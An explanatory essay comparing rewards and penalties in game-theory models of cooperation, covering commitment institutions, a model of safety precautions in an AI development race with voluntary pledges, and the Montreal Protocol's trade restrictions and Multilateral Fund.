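| Both firms choose the high-profit technology | 2 each | 0.5 each |
| Both firms choose the low-profit technology | 0 each | 0 each |

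They first spent the whole budget on compliance. Coordination rose with the budget in both games, and rewards did better than penalties at every budget. Then they fixed the budget at 1 per firm and varied the share spent on joining. In Game 2, coordination under rewards stayed close to its maximum until more than 90 per cent of the budget went to joining. Under penalties, it peaked when about 60 per cent went to joining and then fell sharply. In Game 1, coordination was low throughout, and under rewards it fell steadily as the share for joining rose.

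Ogbo and colleagues attribute the difference to Game 1's naturally strong incentives to coordinate, which leave little for joining payments to improve. The payoffs suggest nearly the opposite, because each firm in Game 1 prefers the high-profit technology whatever the other does. A firm that takes it and keeps the compensation gains 2 at the expense of a partner that complies. A budget of 1 is too small to offset that gain, and spending part of it on joining leaves even less for compliance.

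In Game 2, a firm gains only 0.5 from the same violation. If the other firm takes the high-profit technology, a firm earns 0.5 more by complying, because firms earn so little when both use that technology. Compliance therefore needs little support, and most of the budget can go to paying firms to join.

Ogbo and colleagues describe rewards as consistently better than penalties, but their results include exceptions when they divide the budget. In Game 1, penalties often did slightly better, by up to about 7.5 percentage points. In Game 2, rewards did better by 31 points when 10 per cent of a budget of 1 went to joining, but penalties did better by 11 points when 60 per cent of a budget of 0.9 went to joining. Han's model would predict this, because a penalty loses its main disadvantage once the institution pays for joining separately.

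They recommend further work on hybrid schemes, in which rewards secure participation and targeted penalties deter persistent violators. They also suggest that an institution could shift money between paying parties to join and paying them to comply as it observes what they do. They didn't model either idea, although their combination of joining payments and penalties is close to the first.

### Signing and then leaving

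Players in Han's model can't withdraw once they have signed, while parties to a real agreement often can. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) adds this option. After deciding whether to commit, either player can exit, which ends the game. Both players then get a fixed payoff between 0 and 1, which is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. If the commitment forms, each player pays the full cost ε instead of half.

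Without incentives, the option to exit made players slightly more willing to commit, but they then tended to leave. Cooperation fell almost to zero if the commitment had any cost.

Song and Han compared two ways of rewarding signers. A strict rule pays only those who cooperate, while a flexible rule also pays those who exit. Suppose the exit payoff and the reward are both 0.5. Leaving out the cost of the commitment, a signer earns:

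| What the signer does | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cooperates with a defector | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Exits | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Under the strict rule, cooperating is better than exiting if the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. Under the flexible rule, that likelihood must exceed 75 per cent, because exiting is safe and yields nearly as much.

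The simulations show the same weakness. Under the strict rule, with an exit payoff of 0.1, a reward above about 0.75 moved the population from defection to widespread cooperation. When Song and Han raised the exit payoff, false signers became rarer and conditional cooperators stayed common. Under the flexible rule, a higher exit payoff helped players who signed, collected the reward and left, and conditional cooperators became less common.

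The flexible rule sometimes still left the players better off in total, mainly when exiting was profitable and the reward was no more than 0.5. Under the strict rule, a small reward discourages players from taking a valuable alternative without producing enough cooperation to make up for it. Doubling the cost of the commitment from 0.1 to 0.2 shifted the advantage towards the strict rule. High commitment costs could also make total welfare negative even when most players cooperated, as Han's rewards can when ε is above 2.

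Exiting is less harmful in this model than in most safety agreements. It ends the game for both players, so a player who leaves can't exploit the other or benefit from the other's cooperation. A developer that signed a safety agreement and later closed its project would be like such a player, but one that withdrew and continued without the precautions would be closer to a defector, even if the agreement allowed withdrawal. The welfare measure, like that of Nguyen and colleagues, also leaves out anyone else the players put at risk. Both points favour paying parties for the precautions they take, and giving nothing to those that sign and withdraw.

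### When staying out means getting nothing

An earlier result appears to contradict Han's. Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012), in *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, found that penalties are much more effective when parties are free to stay out, but rewards are hardly more effective.

Their model is a public goods game with an entrance fee. Players who stay out get 0. Those who enter can contribute c, which the organiser multiplies and divides among the other participants. As in the model of Chen and colleagues, the institution has a fixed budget per participant, I, to divide among contributors as rewards or among free riders as penalties. If everyone must take part, penalties guarantee full cooperation from any starting point only if I exceeds c. If players can stay out, I only has to exceed c/n, where n is the group size. For five players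 who can each contribute 1, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.2 per participant.

Suppose the multiplier is 3, the entrance fee is 0.5 and the penalty budget is 0.25 per participant. The population can then escape from universal free riding as follows:

1. When everyone free rides, each participant loses the fee of 0.5 and a further 0.25 in penalties. Staying out is better, so players leave.
2. Once most players are outside, two contributors who meet earn 1.5 each, so contributing can spread.
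3. If contributors fill the groups, a lone free rider saves 1 by not contributing but bears the whole penalty of 1.25. Free riding can no longer return.

The second step can fail many times. In a group of two, a lone free rider faces a penalty of only 0.5, so free riding is still profitable while groups are small. Sasaki and colleagues report that the population may swing violently between contributing, free riding and staying out before cooperation takes hold. If the agreement is meant to prevent a catastrophe, a single swing away from contributing could allow it to happen.

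Rewards don't benefit in the same way. Full cooperation still requires a budget above c per participant, because the institution has to divide the money among all the contributors. With the values above, the option to stay out makes things worse if the reward budget is between 0.2 and about 0.28 per participant. Compulsory participation would produce some cooperation in that range, but when participation is optional, everyone ends up staying out.

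The two models differ in what happens to a player who refuses. In Han's model, a player who refuses the commitment stays in the game and can still defect and exploit anyone who cooperates without a commitment. In the model by Sasaki and colleagues, nobody can play without accepting the institution's penalties. Players who stay out can avoid a bad agreement, but they gain nothing from other people's contributions.

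The two models also assume different budgets. Han's institution gives every compliant player the same reward, however many there are. In the other model the budget is fixed, so each contributor's reward shrinks as more players contribute, while a lone free rider receives the whole budget as a penalty. This makes penalties more effective relative to rewards than they are in Han's model, so part of the disagreement would remain even if both models treated outsiders the same way.

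Bravo and Squazzoni's experiment points towards Han's result, since their fine lost its advantage once students could sit out. However, the result of Sasaki and colleagues requires a fine large enough to deter a lone free rider, and the fine in this experiment was too small to do that.

A safety agreement is usually closer to Han's model in that a state or company that refuses to sign can carry on with the risky activity. It is also harder to sustain than the arrangement in either model, because outsiders benefit from the precautions that others take. Sasaki assumes that the institution can ban anyone who won't pay the entrance fee. To rely on small penalties in the same way, the parties would have to control something that outsiders need, such as access to a market or a technology, and be willing to withhold it.

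## Rewards, penalties and voluntary commitments in a model of the AI race

In the games so far, a precaution takes money or effort. For an AI developer it also takes time, and if the first to finish wins most of the market, a developer can lose everything through a small delay. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race, and two later papers by largely the same group add peer incentives and voluntary pledges. In the model, penalties usually curb unsafe development better than rewards do, but they can also deter risks that the developers would have been better off taking. Penalising only the developers that break a pledge avoids this problem. However, the case for doing so assumes that a disaster harms nobody outside the race.

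### Two developers and one prize

Two developers race to complete W steps of work. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost c, and completes one step, or skips them and completes s steps, where s is more than 1. The two share an income of b per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize, B, which they split if they finish together.

An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability is p for a developer that skipped precautions in every round and p/2 for one that skipped them in half the rounds.

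In the main example, W is 100, B is 10,000, b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5. The payoffs below are averages per round and leave out b and c, which hardly matter because the prize is so large. Two safe developers split the prize after 100 rounds and get 50 each. Two unsafe developers finish in about 67 rounds and get 75 each if there is no disaster. An unsafe developer that races a safe one takes the whole prize and gets 150.

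| What the developer does | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions | 50 | 0 |
| Skips precautions | 150 × (1 − p) | 75 × (1 − p) |

### Three zones

Two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if 75 × (1 − p) is more than 50, which is true when the risk, p, is below about 0.33. In general, this boundary is 1 − 1/s.

Which behaviour spreads is a separate question. Suppose half the developers in a large population are safe and half are unsafe. A safe developer averages 25 per round and an unsafe one averages 112.5 × (1 − p), where p is the risk, so safe developers are ahead only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78 here. The two boundaries divide the range of risk into three zones.

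| Risk of disaster | Better for the developers | What spreads | Name of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Innovation |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Dilemma |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Compliance |

At a risk of 0.6, for example, two safe developers get 50 each and two unsafe ones get 30 each. But a developer with a safe rival can raise its payoff from 50 to 60 by skipping precautions. Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs regulation only in the dilemma zone.

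Even in the compliance zone, safety isn't guaranteed. At a risk of 0.9, a developer with an unsafe rival gets 7.5 by skipping precautions and nothing by taking them. Two developers that start out unsafe could therefore stay that way. The model shows only that safe behaviour takes over more easily than unsafe behaviour in a large population whose members copy those who do well and occasionally experiment.

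Starting safe and then copying the rival doesn't help either, though this strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games. After one safe round against an unsafe rival, the copier is half a step behind and never catches up, so it loses the whole prize. Inspections that cost an unsafe developer a round's income also make no difference, because that income is tiny compared with the prize.

The dilemma zone grows when more developers take part, because an unsafe developer is then more likely to win. Higher speeds move both boundaries up.

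| Speed without precautions | Unsafe is better for the developers below | Safety spreads above, with two developers | Safety spreads above, with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

In a very long race, where the prize is too distant to matter, the conflict can reverse. With the same income and costs and no inspections, developers that start safe and copy their rivals can withstand competition from unsafe ones at risks between 0.25 and 0.5, even though they would all earn more in that range by skipping precautions.

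### How firm the boundaries are

The lower boundary depends on averaging payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers win the same 10,000 as two safe ones, only 33 rounds sooner. Averaging therefore amounts to assuming that they can immediately start another, equally valuable race. If developers cared about their total earnings instead, skipping precautions would be better for both only at risks below about 0.7 per cent, and the innovation zone would almost disappear. Having a technology early is worth something, so the right boundary probably lies between the two.

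The upper boundary depends on which strategies the model allows. A developer that skipped precautions in two rounds would finish in 99 rounds, one ahead of a safe rival, and win the whole prize. Because it would be unsafe only about 2 per cent of the time, its chance of disaster would be below 2 per cent even if p were 0.9. The model excludes this strategy, but a real developer could use it, and an agreement would have to detect such small violations.

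The upper boundary also depends on the winner taking the whole prize. If the loser received a quarter of the prize after 100 rounds, the boundary would fall from 0.78 to 0.6.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a short version of the race with online participants and analysed data from 338 of them. Each pair played at least five rounds, and every further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units. The speeds and the payoffs per round were the same as in the main example, and the maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

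In the original model, a 60 per cent risk falls in the dilemma zone and a 90 per cent risk in the compliance zone, but participants skipped precautions about equally often at both. They were more likely to skip them if they had fallen behind or if their rival had just skipped them. For a participant who was level with the rival and had just made a safe choice, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons, and they caution that the associations may not be causal.

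The experiment isn't an exact test of the zones. Its races ended at random, so skipping precautions didn't bring the prize any sooner, and two unsafe participants could expect to earn more than two safe ones only if the maximum risk was below about 13 per cent. Frontier language models that played the same race followed more extreme policies than people did, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

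### Slowing down unsafe rivals

In most of the earlier models, an incentive changes what a party earns. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) instead lets developers change each other's speed. A developer might slow an unsafe rival by reporting its misconduct or refusing to collaborate with it, and might speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

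Punishers in this model always take precautions. If a rival skips them, the punisher slows it down from the next round on. Suppose this slows both developers by 1.125 steps per round. The rival's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.375, and the punisher stops making progress. The rival still wins, but the race takes r = (W − 1.125)/(s − 1.125) rounds, or about 264, so its prize averages only 38 per round instead of 150.

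In a population split equally between punishers and unsafe developers, the punishers do better if (1 − p) × (75 + 38) is less than 50, where p is the risk. In general, the risk must exceed 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r), which is about 0.56 in this example. Penalties shrink the dilemma zone from risks of 0.33–0.78 to risks of 0.33–0.56. With a slowdown of 1.5 or more, neither developer finishes and the dilemma zone disappears.

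These penalties work at a leverage of 1 and can work at lower leverage. Unlike a party in the public goods game, a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the race, so it gives up almost nothing by slowing both down.

The result again depends on averaging. If the slowdown is the same for both, the unsafe developer stays ahead, and below 1.5 it eventually collects the full 10,000. A developer that cared mainly about being first would hardly be deterred. But the model leaves out what others could do with the extra time. A race that takes 264 rounds instead of 67 might leave room for safety research that lowers the risk.

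Punishers also face the second-order free rider problem. When all developers act safely, those that never penalise do as well as punishers and can replace them by chance. Unsafe developers can then return, and the population cycles.

### Speeding up safe ones

Rewarders also always take precautions, and they speed up a rival that does the same. Suppose this slows the giver by 1.5 steps per round and speeds up the recipient by 3. Two rewarders each move at 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5 steps per round, so they finish in 40 rounds and each get 125 per round. Safety then has the advantage over unsafe development at any risk above 1 − 2.5/(3s), or about 0.44, which is better than the 0.56 in the penalty example.

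Unlike penalties, rewards move the boundary only if their leverage is above 1, meaning that the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the gain only equals the loss, the boundary stays at 0.78.

Rewarders are also easy to exploit. A safe developer that accepts help and gives none moves at 4 steps per round and wins 400 per round, while the rewarder gets nothing. Rewarders therefore remain rare, but they are still useful because they can displace unsafe developers before ordinary safe developers displace the rewarders. In the dilemma zone, Han and colleagues found that penalties reduced unsafe development at least as well as rewards did, except when help slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient a lot, as in this example.

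Two developers that could more than double their speed by helping each other would have good reason to do so without a safety agreement. Helping could also be dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the key quantity is how far the most advanced AI has moved ahead of a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and rises at a fixed rate. Under these assumptions, a reward that speeds up even a careful developer could increase the danger.

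When both punishers and rewarders were present, the punishers displaced the rewarders, and the amount of unsafe development was about the same as with penalties alone. Punishers develop safely, so they receive help from rewarders, but they don't help rewarders in return. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Andreoni and colleagues and by Sefton and colleagues, where the combination worked best. But participants in those experiments could use both rewards and penalties, while no player in the race model can. The two kinds of enforcer compete in the model, so the result doesn't rule out that a single body could combine rewards and penalties successfully.

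### When penalties suppress useful risks

Penalties can also leave everyone worse off when the risk is low. Suppose the risk is 0.1, and a punisher can slow an unsafe rival by 1 if it slows itself by 0.3. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher overtakes and wins after about 142 rounds, with a payoff of 70 per round. Safe behaviour takes over, and everyone gets 50. Without penalties, everyone would have skipped precautions and averaged 67.5.

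Penalties can suppress risk-taking that would have left the group better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards didn't cause this in their simulations, because ordinary safe developers displaced the rewarders, and unsafe developers then displaced the ordinary safe developers. They therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown, as it often is before a technology is widely used. When the risk is clearly high early on, as with new aircraft or medical products, they suggest that penalties may work better.

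This advice is unsound because one kind of mistake could be far worse than the other. Over-regulation in the example costs developers about a quarter of their earnings, while under-regulation could lead to an irreversible disaster. The "group" also includes only the developers. A firm that can cripple a competitor with little loss to itself and take its prize has a motive to do so whether or not the competitor is unsafe. Han and colleagues mention cyber-attacks as an example but leave such motives out of the model.

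Regulation can also fail by being too weak. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, modelled one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. If a badly designed rule sets a minimum safety standard for the second company, the first may cut its own safety work and rely on the second to compensate. Overall safety can then be lower than without the rule. Better-designed rules raised both safety and the two companies' payoffs. An earlier version (2025) adds that rational developers might seek out such rules because they bind both sides.

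### Penalising only those who break a pledge

A regulator would have to know which zone a race is in to avoid over-regulation. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) proposed leaving that judgement to the developers. Before the race, each can pledge to take precautions. The pledge takes effect only if both make it, and making it may slightly reduce a developer's payoff. Developers that break the pledge face a slowdown, while those that refuse to make it can skip precautions without penalty.

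The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Willing to pledge | If both have pledged | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe pledger | Yes | Safe, but never penalises | Unsafe |
| Punisher | Yes | Safe, and penalises violations | Unsafe |
| False pledger | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Safe refuser | No | – | Safe |
| Unsafe refuser | No | – | Unsafe |

The table illustrates this with payoffs at two levels of risk, ignoring the cost of pledging. The last row assumes a penalty that slows both developers by 1.

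| What happens | Payoff at a risk of 0.1 | Payoff at a risk of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pledge and keep the pledge | 50 | 50 |
| One refuses, so both are unsafe | 67.5 | 30 |
| A developer breaks the pledge without penalty | 135 | 60 |
| A developer breaks the pledge and a punisher slows it | 45 | 20 |

At a risk of 0.1, developers are better off refusing to pledge, and those who refuse and skip precautions take over. At 0.6, refusing is a bad choice because the rival then skips precautions too, so both get 30 instead of 50. The penalty is needed only to stop developers from pledging falsely, which would otherwise earn them 60. Han and colleagues report that at still higher risks, most developers stay safe without pledging.

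This differs from Han's earlier model, in which an institution could pay parties to join. In the race model, the rival's reaction is enough to make refusing to join unattractive in the dilemma zone.

Han and colleagues compared penalties for every unsafe developer with penalties only for those that broke a pledge. They found much the same pattern whether the penalties came from rivals or from an institution outside the race, such as the European Union or the United Nations.

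| Zone | Penalties for all unsafe developers | Penalties only for broken pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Strong penalties suppress useful risks | Developers refuse to pledge and take the risks |
| Dilemma | Unsafe development stays common if penalties are weak or inefficient | Unsafe development becomes rarer in most cases |
| Compliance | Developers are safe | Developers are safe |

Peer penalties have to be reasonably efficient. If slowing a rival by 1 also slows the punisher by 1, some false pledgers survive. Safe pledgers make this worse because they are second-order free riders, who keep their own pledges but leave the punishing to others.

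When an institution imposes the penalties, no party has to make a sacrifice to punish a violator, but the penalties still have to be large enough to deter violations. If the institution slows violators by 0.5 from the second round on, a violator moves at the same speed as its safe rival but keeps its half-step lead from the first round and wins the whole prize. A party would then benefit from breaking the pledge at any risk below about 0.5. With a slowdown of 1, the safe rival overtakes the violator and wins.

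With this approach, the regulator doesn't need to know the risk, but the developers still have to respond to it correctly. In the model, they do so by copying whoever earned more in earlier races, which works for setbacks that happen often. If a disaster is rare or has never happened, developers that take the risk will look successful until the first one occurs.

The researchers left pledges among more than two developers for later work. Suppose five developers face a risk of 0.6. Each gets 20 per round if all five keep a pledge, but only 12 if one refuses and the others respond by racing. Refusal is still unattractive, but only because the others give up their precautions. If the others kept their precautions, the refuser would win the whole prize. The pledge therefore has to lapse when anyone refuses, as in Gerber and Wichardt's deposit agreement, so a single reckless developer can end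 it for everyone.

### When outsiders bear the damage

Letting developers refuse looks harmless in the model because the developer that takes the risk also bears the loss from a disaster. Han and colleagues defended this assumption in the paper on peer incentives by arguing that the risks of AI fall more on individual developers or users than on everyone collectively. But in the model, developers lose nothing when users are harmed.

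The original paper tested a version in which a disaster also destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings. In a short race, the zones stayed the same, because under the model's payoffs a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has almost no earnings left to destroy. This test therefore doesn't show what would happen if a disaster harmed people outside the race.

Suppose a disaster does outsiders harm worth m times the prize and can happen at most once per race. If everyone's gains and losses are counted, two safe developers are better than two unsafe ones when the risk exceeds (1 − 1/s)/(1 + m). The harm to outsiders doesn't change the developers' own payoffs, so they still prefer a mutual pledge only when the risk exceeds 0.33.

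| Damage to outsiders | Safety is better overall above | Developers prefer a pledge above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Equal to the prize | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 times the prize | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 100 times the prize | 0.003 | 0.33 |

If the risk is 0.1 and the damage is ten times the prize, two unsafe developers together earn 135 per round on average, but outsiders lose 150. Two safe developers together earn 100 and harm nobody. Each developer still prefers the 67.5 it earns when both are unsafe to the 50 it earns when both are safe, so both refuse to pledge, and penalties for broken pledges have no effect.

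The argument for leaving refusers alone therefore fails when outsiders bear much of the damage. Outsiders may need regulation that seems excessive to the developers. They may also benefit from the technology, which makes some risk more acceptable to them. If they gain as much as the developers do, the boundary for damage of ten times the prize rises from 0.03 to about 0.06, which is still far below 0.33.

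One remedy is to make developers pay for the damage. If they had to pay all of it, they would prefer the pledge at any risk above 0.03, and the voluntary approach would work again. But a developer that has just lost everything can't pay ten times the prize, so the money would have to come from elsewhere, such as insurance or a deposit paid before the race.

### When everyone bears the damage

A catastrophe could also be large enough to ruin every racer, but Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this may not make them more careful. Suppose a developer can spend 1 to deploy a powerful AI system before its rival. The system is worth 6 and has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. If it isn't safe, both developers lose 10. Deploying first gives 3 − 5 − 1 = −3 on average, and letting the rival deploy gives −5, so the developer deploys at an expected loss.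 If the catastrophe took 100 from each developer instead of 10, the payoffs would be −48 and −50. The difference is still 2, because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whichever developer deploys first.

A developer that believes it is safer than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry, and deploying first seems more urgent the worse the catastrophe would be. If the developer gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's only 40 per cent, the gap between deploying first and letting the rival deploy grows from 2 to 3 when a catastrophe means a loss of 10, and to 12 when it means a loss of 100.

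Tan proposes penalizing the developer that causes the catastrophe and rewarding the one that comes second. The penalty is liability for twice the loss to each player, to reflect the loss to both, and the reward is a share of the prize. In the example, a guaranteed third of the prize would make deploying first and coming second equally attractive, at −4 each. Tan considers the two measures complementary, since liability makes rushing less attractive and sharing makes losing less bad. Although no court could collect damages after an existential catastrophe, Tan argues that the prospect of liability for smaller disasters should still deter developers, because they can't tell in advance how bad a failure will be.

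Tan's result depends on the rival deploying if the developer waits. If both wait, each gets 0, which is better than the −3 from deploying first. An agreement could then hold without penalties if each developer trusted the other to wait. If the system is worth more than 12, a developer does better by deploying even if the rival would have waited, so trust alone would not sustain the agreement.

Restraint is also possible in other recent models. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), countries can favour a moratorium out of self-interest when the cost of an uncontrolled system exceeds the benefit of winning. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms race despite a negative expected payoff once the market is large enough, but that commitment devices can improve welfare in some circumstances.

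The timing of an agreement may also matter. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can choose any speed from a complete pause to a full race. In the pattern of behaviour the paper studies, two firms that are level both pause if their systems aren't too far above the safety threshold, but race if they are well above it. A firm that is behind always races, as participants in the experiment also tended to do. This suggests that a pledge has the best chance while developers are close together and not far ahead of what safety research can handle.

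## The Montreal Protocol: a treaty that used payments and trade restrictions

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, destroy ozone. They do the same damage wherever they escape, as the OECD noted in 1997, so each country could keep using them and rely on the others to stop. The treaty threatens non-members with trade restrictions and pays developing countries to comply. According to Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), almost every country has joined and compliance is nearly perfect. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances are now gone.

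### What the parties promised

The original text, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covered five CFCs and three halons, a related group of chemicals. Each party had to freeze its consumption of the CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 per cent from July 1993 and by 50 per cent from July 1998. Production limits followed the same schedule but were slightly higher. The text required only a freeze for halons.

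The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, imports 10 and exports 30 consumes 80. But from 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty. If the 30 tonnes went to such a country, the exporter would have a consumption of 110 tonnes and would have to make deeper cuts elsewhere.

Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person could delay meeting each limit by ten years, provided they stayed below that level in the meantime. They eventually had to meet the same limits as rich countries. The delay made joining cheaper and the first obligations easier to keep.

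The parties have since tightened the treaty many times. At a meeting in London in 1990, they added ten more CFCs and two other chemicals, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2018). The original text let the parties speed up the schedule for chemicals the treaty already covered if a two-thirds majority, representing at least half of the parties' consumption, voted for the change. The decision bound even the parties that voted against it.

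### Restricting trade with outsiders

The treaty required its parties to stop importing the original CFCs and halons from non-parties by 1990. The amended text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, also bans exports to non-parties from 1993. Parties had to list products that contain the chemicals and stop importing those products from non-parties. They also agreed to discourage exports of the relevant technology and to give no new subsidies or aid for exporting it.

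A state outside the treaty is exempt from the trade restrictions if the parties find that it meets the same limits and reports its data, so the restrictions penalize free riding rather than refusal to sign. A state that has joined the treaty but rejects the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. Without this rule, a country could join for the mild early obligations and ignore every later amendment without losing any trade.

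These restrictions mainly affect whether countries join and stay in the treaty. A party that breaks its promises remains a party, so Article 4 does not automatically cut off its trade. But if it withdraws to escape its obligations, it becomes a non-party and faces the restrictions.

### How staying out became the worse choice

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) studied which agreements can be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation this way, though "small" can mean fewer than three or as many as 200, depending on the problem. Barrett later argued that trade restrictions were the main reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol and complied with it.

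For example, suppose members in the five-party game stop trading with outsiders, and each side loses 0.4 units for every trading relationship that ends. An outsider still gains 0.4 from each member's precaution, but now loses 0.4 in trade with that member.

| Other parties that have joined | Net gain from joining | Net gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
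| 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 |

Staying out is better in every row without the trade ban, but with the ban, a party does better by joining once three others have joined. Universal membership is then stable, but so is having no agreement, because the first party to join would cut itself off from trade with everyone else. *Earth stewardship*, citing Barrett, describes this as a change from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination problem. The difficulty is now getting enough countries to join at the same time, rather than keeping them from cheating.

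The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. Members then had up to a year to impose the import ban, so no country had to stop trading with most of the market by itself. In the example, a treaty that takes effect with four members gives each of them 0.2 from the start, and the fifth then gains 1 by joining. Kyoto had a similar condition but no trade penalty for countries that then stayed outside.

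The tipping point depended more on market size than on the number of members. As more countries joined, the refrigerant market open to outsiders shrank until the remaining countries had little choice but to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

A threat to restrict trade works only if members are willing to carry it out. In the table, a member loses as much as the outsider whenever they stop trading, so it might prefer to let others impose the ban. Barrett argues that members had their own reasons to restrict these imports. If they stopped making CFCs but kept buying them or products containing them from outsiders, production would move abroad, which economists call leakage. Members' industries would lose business, and the ozone layer would gain little. Preventing leakage offsets part of what members lose by imposing a ban, which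 weakens the second-order free rider problem. If members in the example lost nothing by imposing it, joining would already be worthwhile once two others had joined.

Barrett reports that the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions because the threat was enough. But the treaty required import bans from 1990, when many countries had not yet joined, so he presumably means the parties never had to use the restrictions against a country that kept refusing to join.

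The parties also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, and dropped the idea after experts judged it impractical. Barrett thinks a climate treaty would need restrictions of this kind to stop leakage, since almost every manufactured product involves some emissions. The trade threat worked for CFCs partly because customs officers could look for a few chemicals and the goods that contained them.

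### Paying the extra cost

Trade restrictions can make a poor country better off joining a treaty than staying out, but still worse off than if there were no treaty. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of meeting their obligations. Rich countries contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses to divide its own budget.

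For hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of refrigerants the treaty now covers, the fund pays manufacturers for new equipment, higher operating costs for a limited time, and necessary patents. Chemical producers that close a plant can claim lost profits, compensation for displaced workers, and the cost of dismantling. The fund also limits its payments. For example, a factory that uses 20 tonnes of HFCs a year to make household refrigerators can get at most $13.76 per kilogram, or about $275,000.

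The Multilateral Fund (2025) reported that its total income had reached $5.06 billion by May 2025. Since 1991 it had approved $4.28 billion for 10,198 projects. It expected these to eliminate 488,766 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys, and they had already eliminated 498,605. The approved funding comes to about $8,600 per weighted tonne eliminated, although some of it went to HFCs, which don't deplete ozone.

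Rich countries renew the fund every three years. The Multilateral Fund lists a first budget of $160 million, then ten budgets of $450 million to $573 million, and one of $965 million for 2024–2026. In November 2026 the parties agreed on only $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. Their expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

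The Ozone Secretariat calls the new budget adequate, but it covers little more than half of even the lower estimate. Slow spending may explain part of the gap, since the fund had $594 million available in May 2025. Still, the negotiation shows a weakness of rewards that also appeared in laboratory experiments. Donors have to agree to pay again every three years, and each new group of chemicals adds to the bill, whereas the threat of a trade ban has taken little to maintain since nearly every country joined.

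A badly designed reward can also encourage the activity it is meant to stop. The Kyoto Protocol let rich countries buy credits for emission cuts in poor ones, and many of the credits came from factories that destroyed HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Barrett cites Michael Wara's estimate that destroying the gas would have cost less than €100 million, about €4.6 billion less than the credits cost. Some factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, so they had reason to make more refrigerant.

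The Multilateral Fund limits this danger by covering costs instead of paying a market price for each tonne. Its HFC rules also exclude factory capacity added after a cut-off date (2020 for some countries, 2024 for others), so a firm can't build a new plant after that date and then ask for money to convert it. But the fund sometimes pays the same firm more than once, because a company that switched from CFCs to HFCs with the fund's help, when HFCs were the recommended substitute, can apply again to replace the HFCs.

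### Payments that depend on results

In Han's model of paying for participation, a payment for signing attracted parties that did not intend to comply. The Multilateral Fund also rewards joining, because only parties can receive its money, but it pays in instalments. For the HFC plans it now finances, a country must commit to a cut of at least 10 per cent and agree not to ask for more money for that step. It must also report what it did with each instalment by the time it requests the next.

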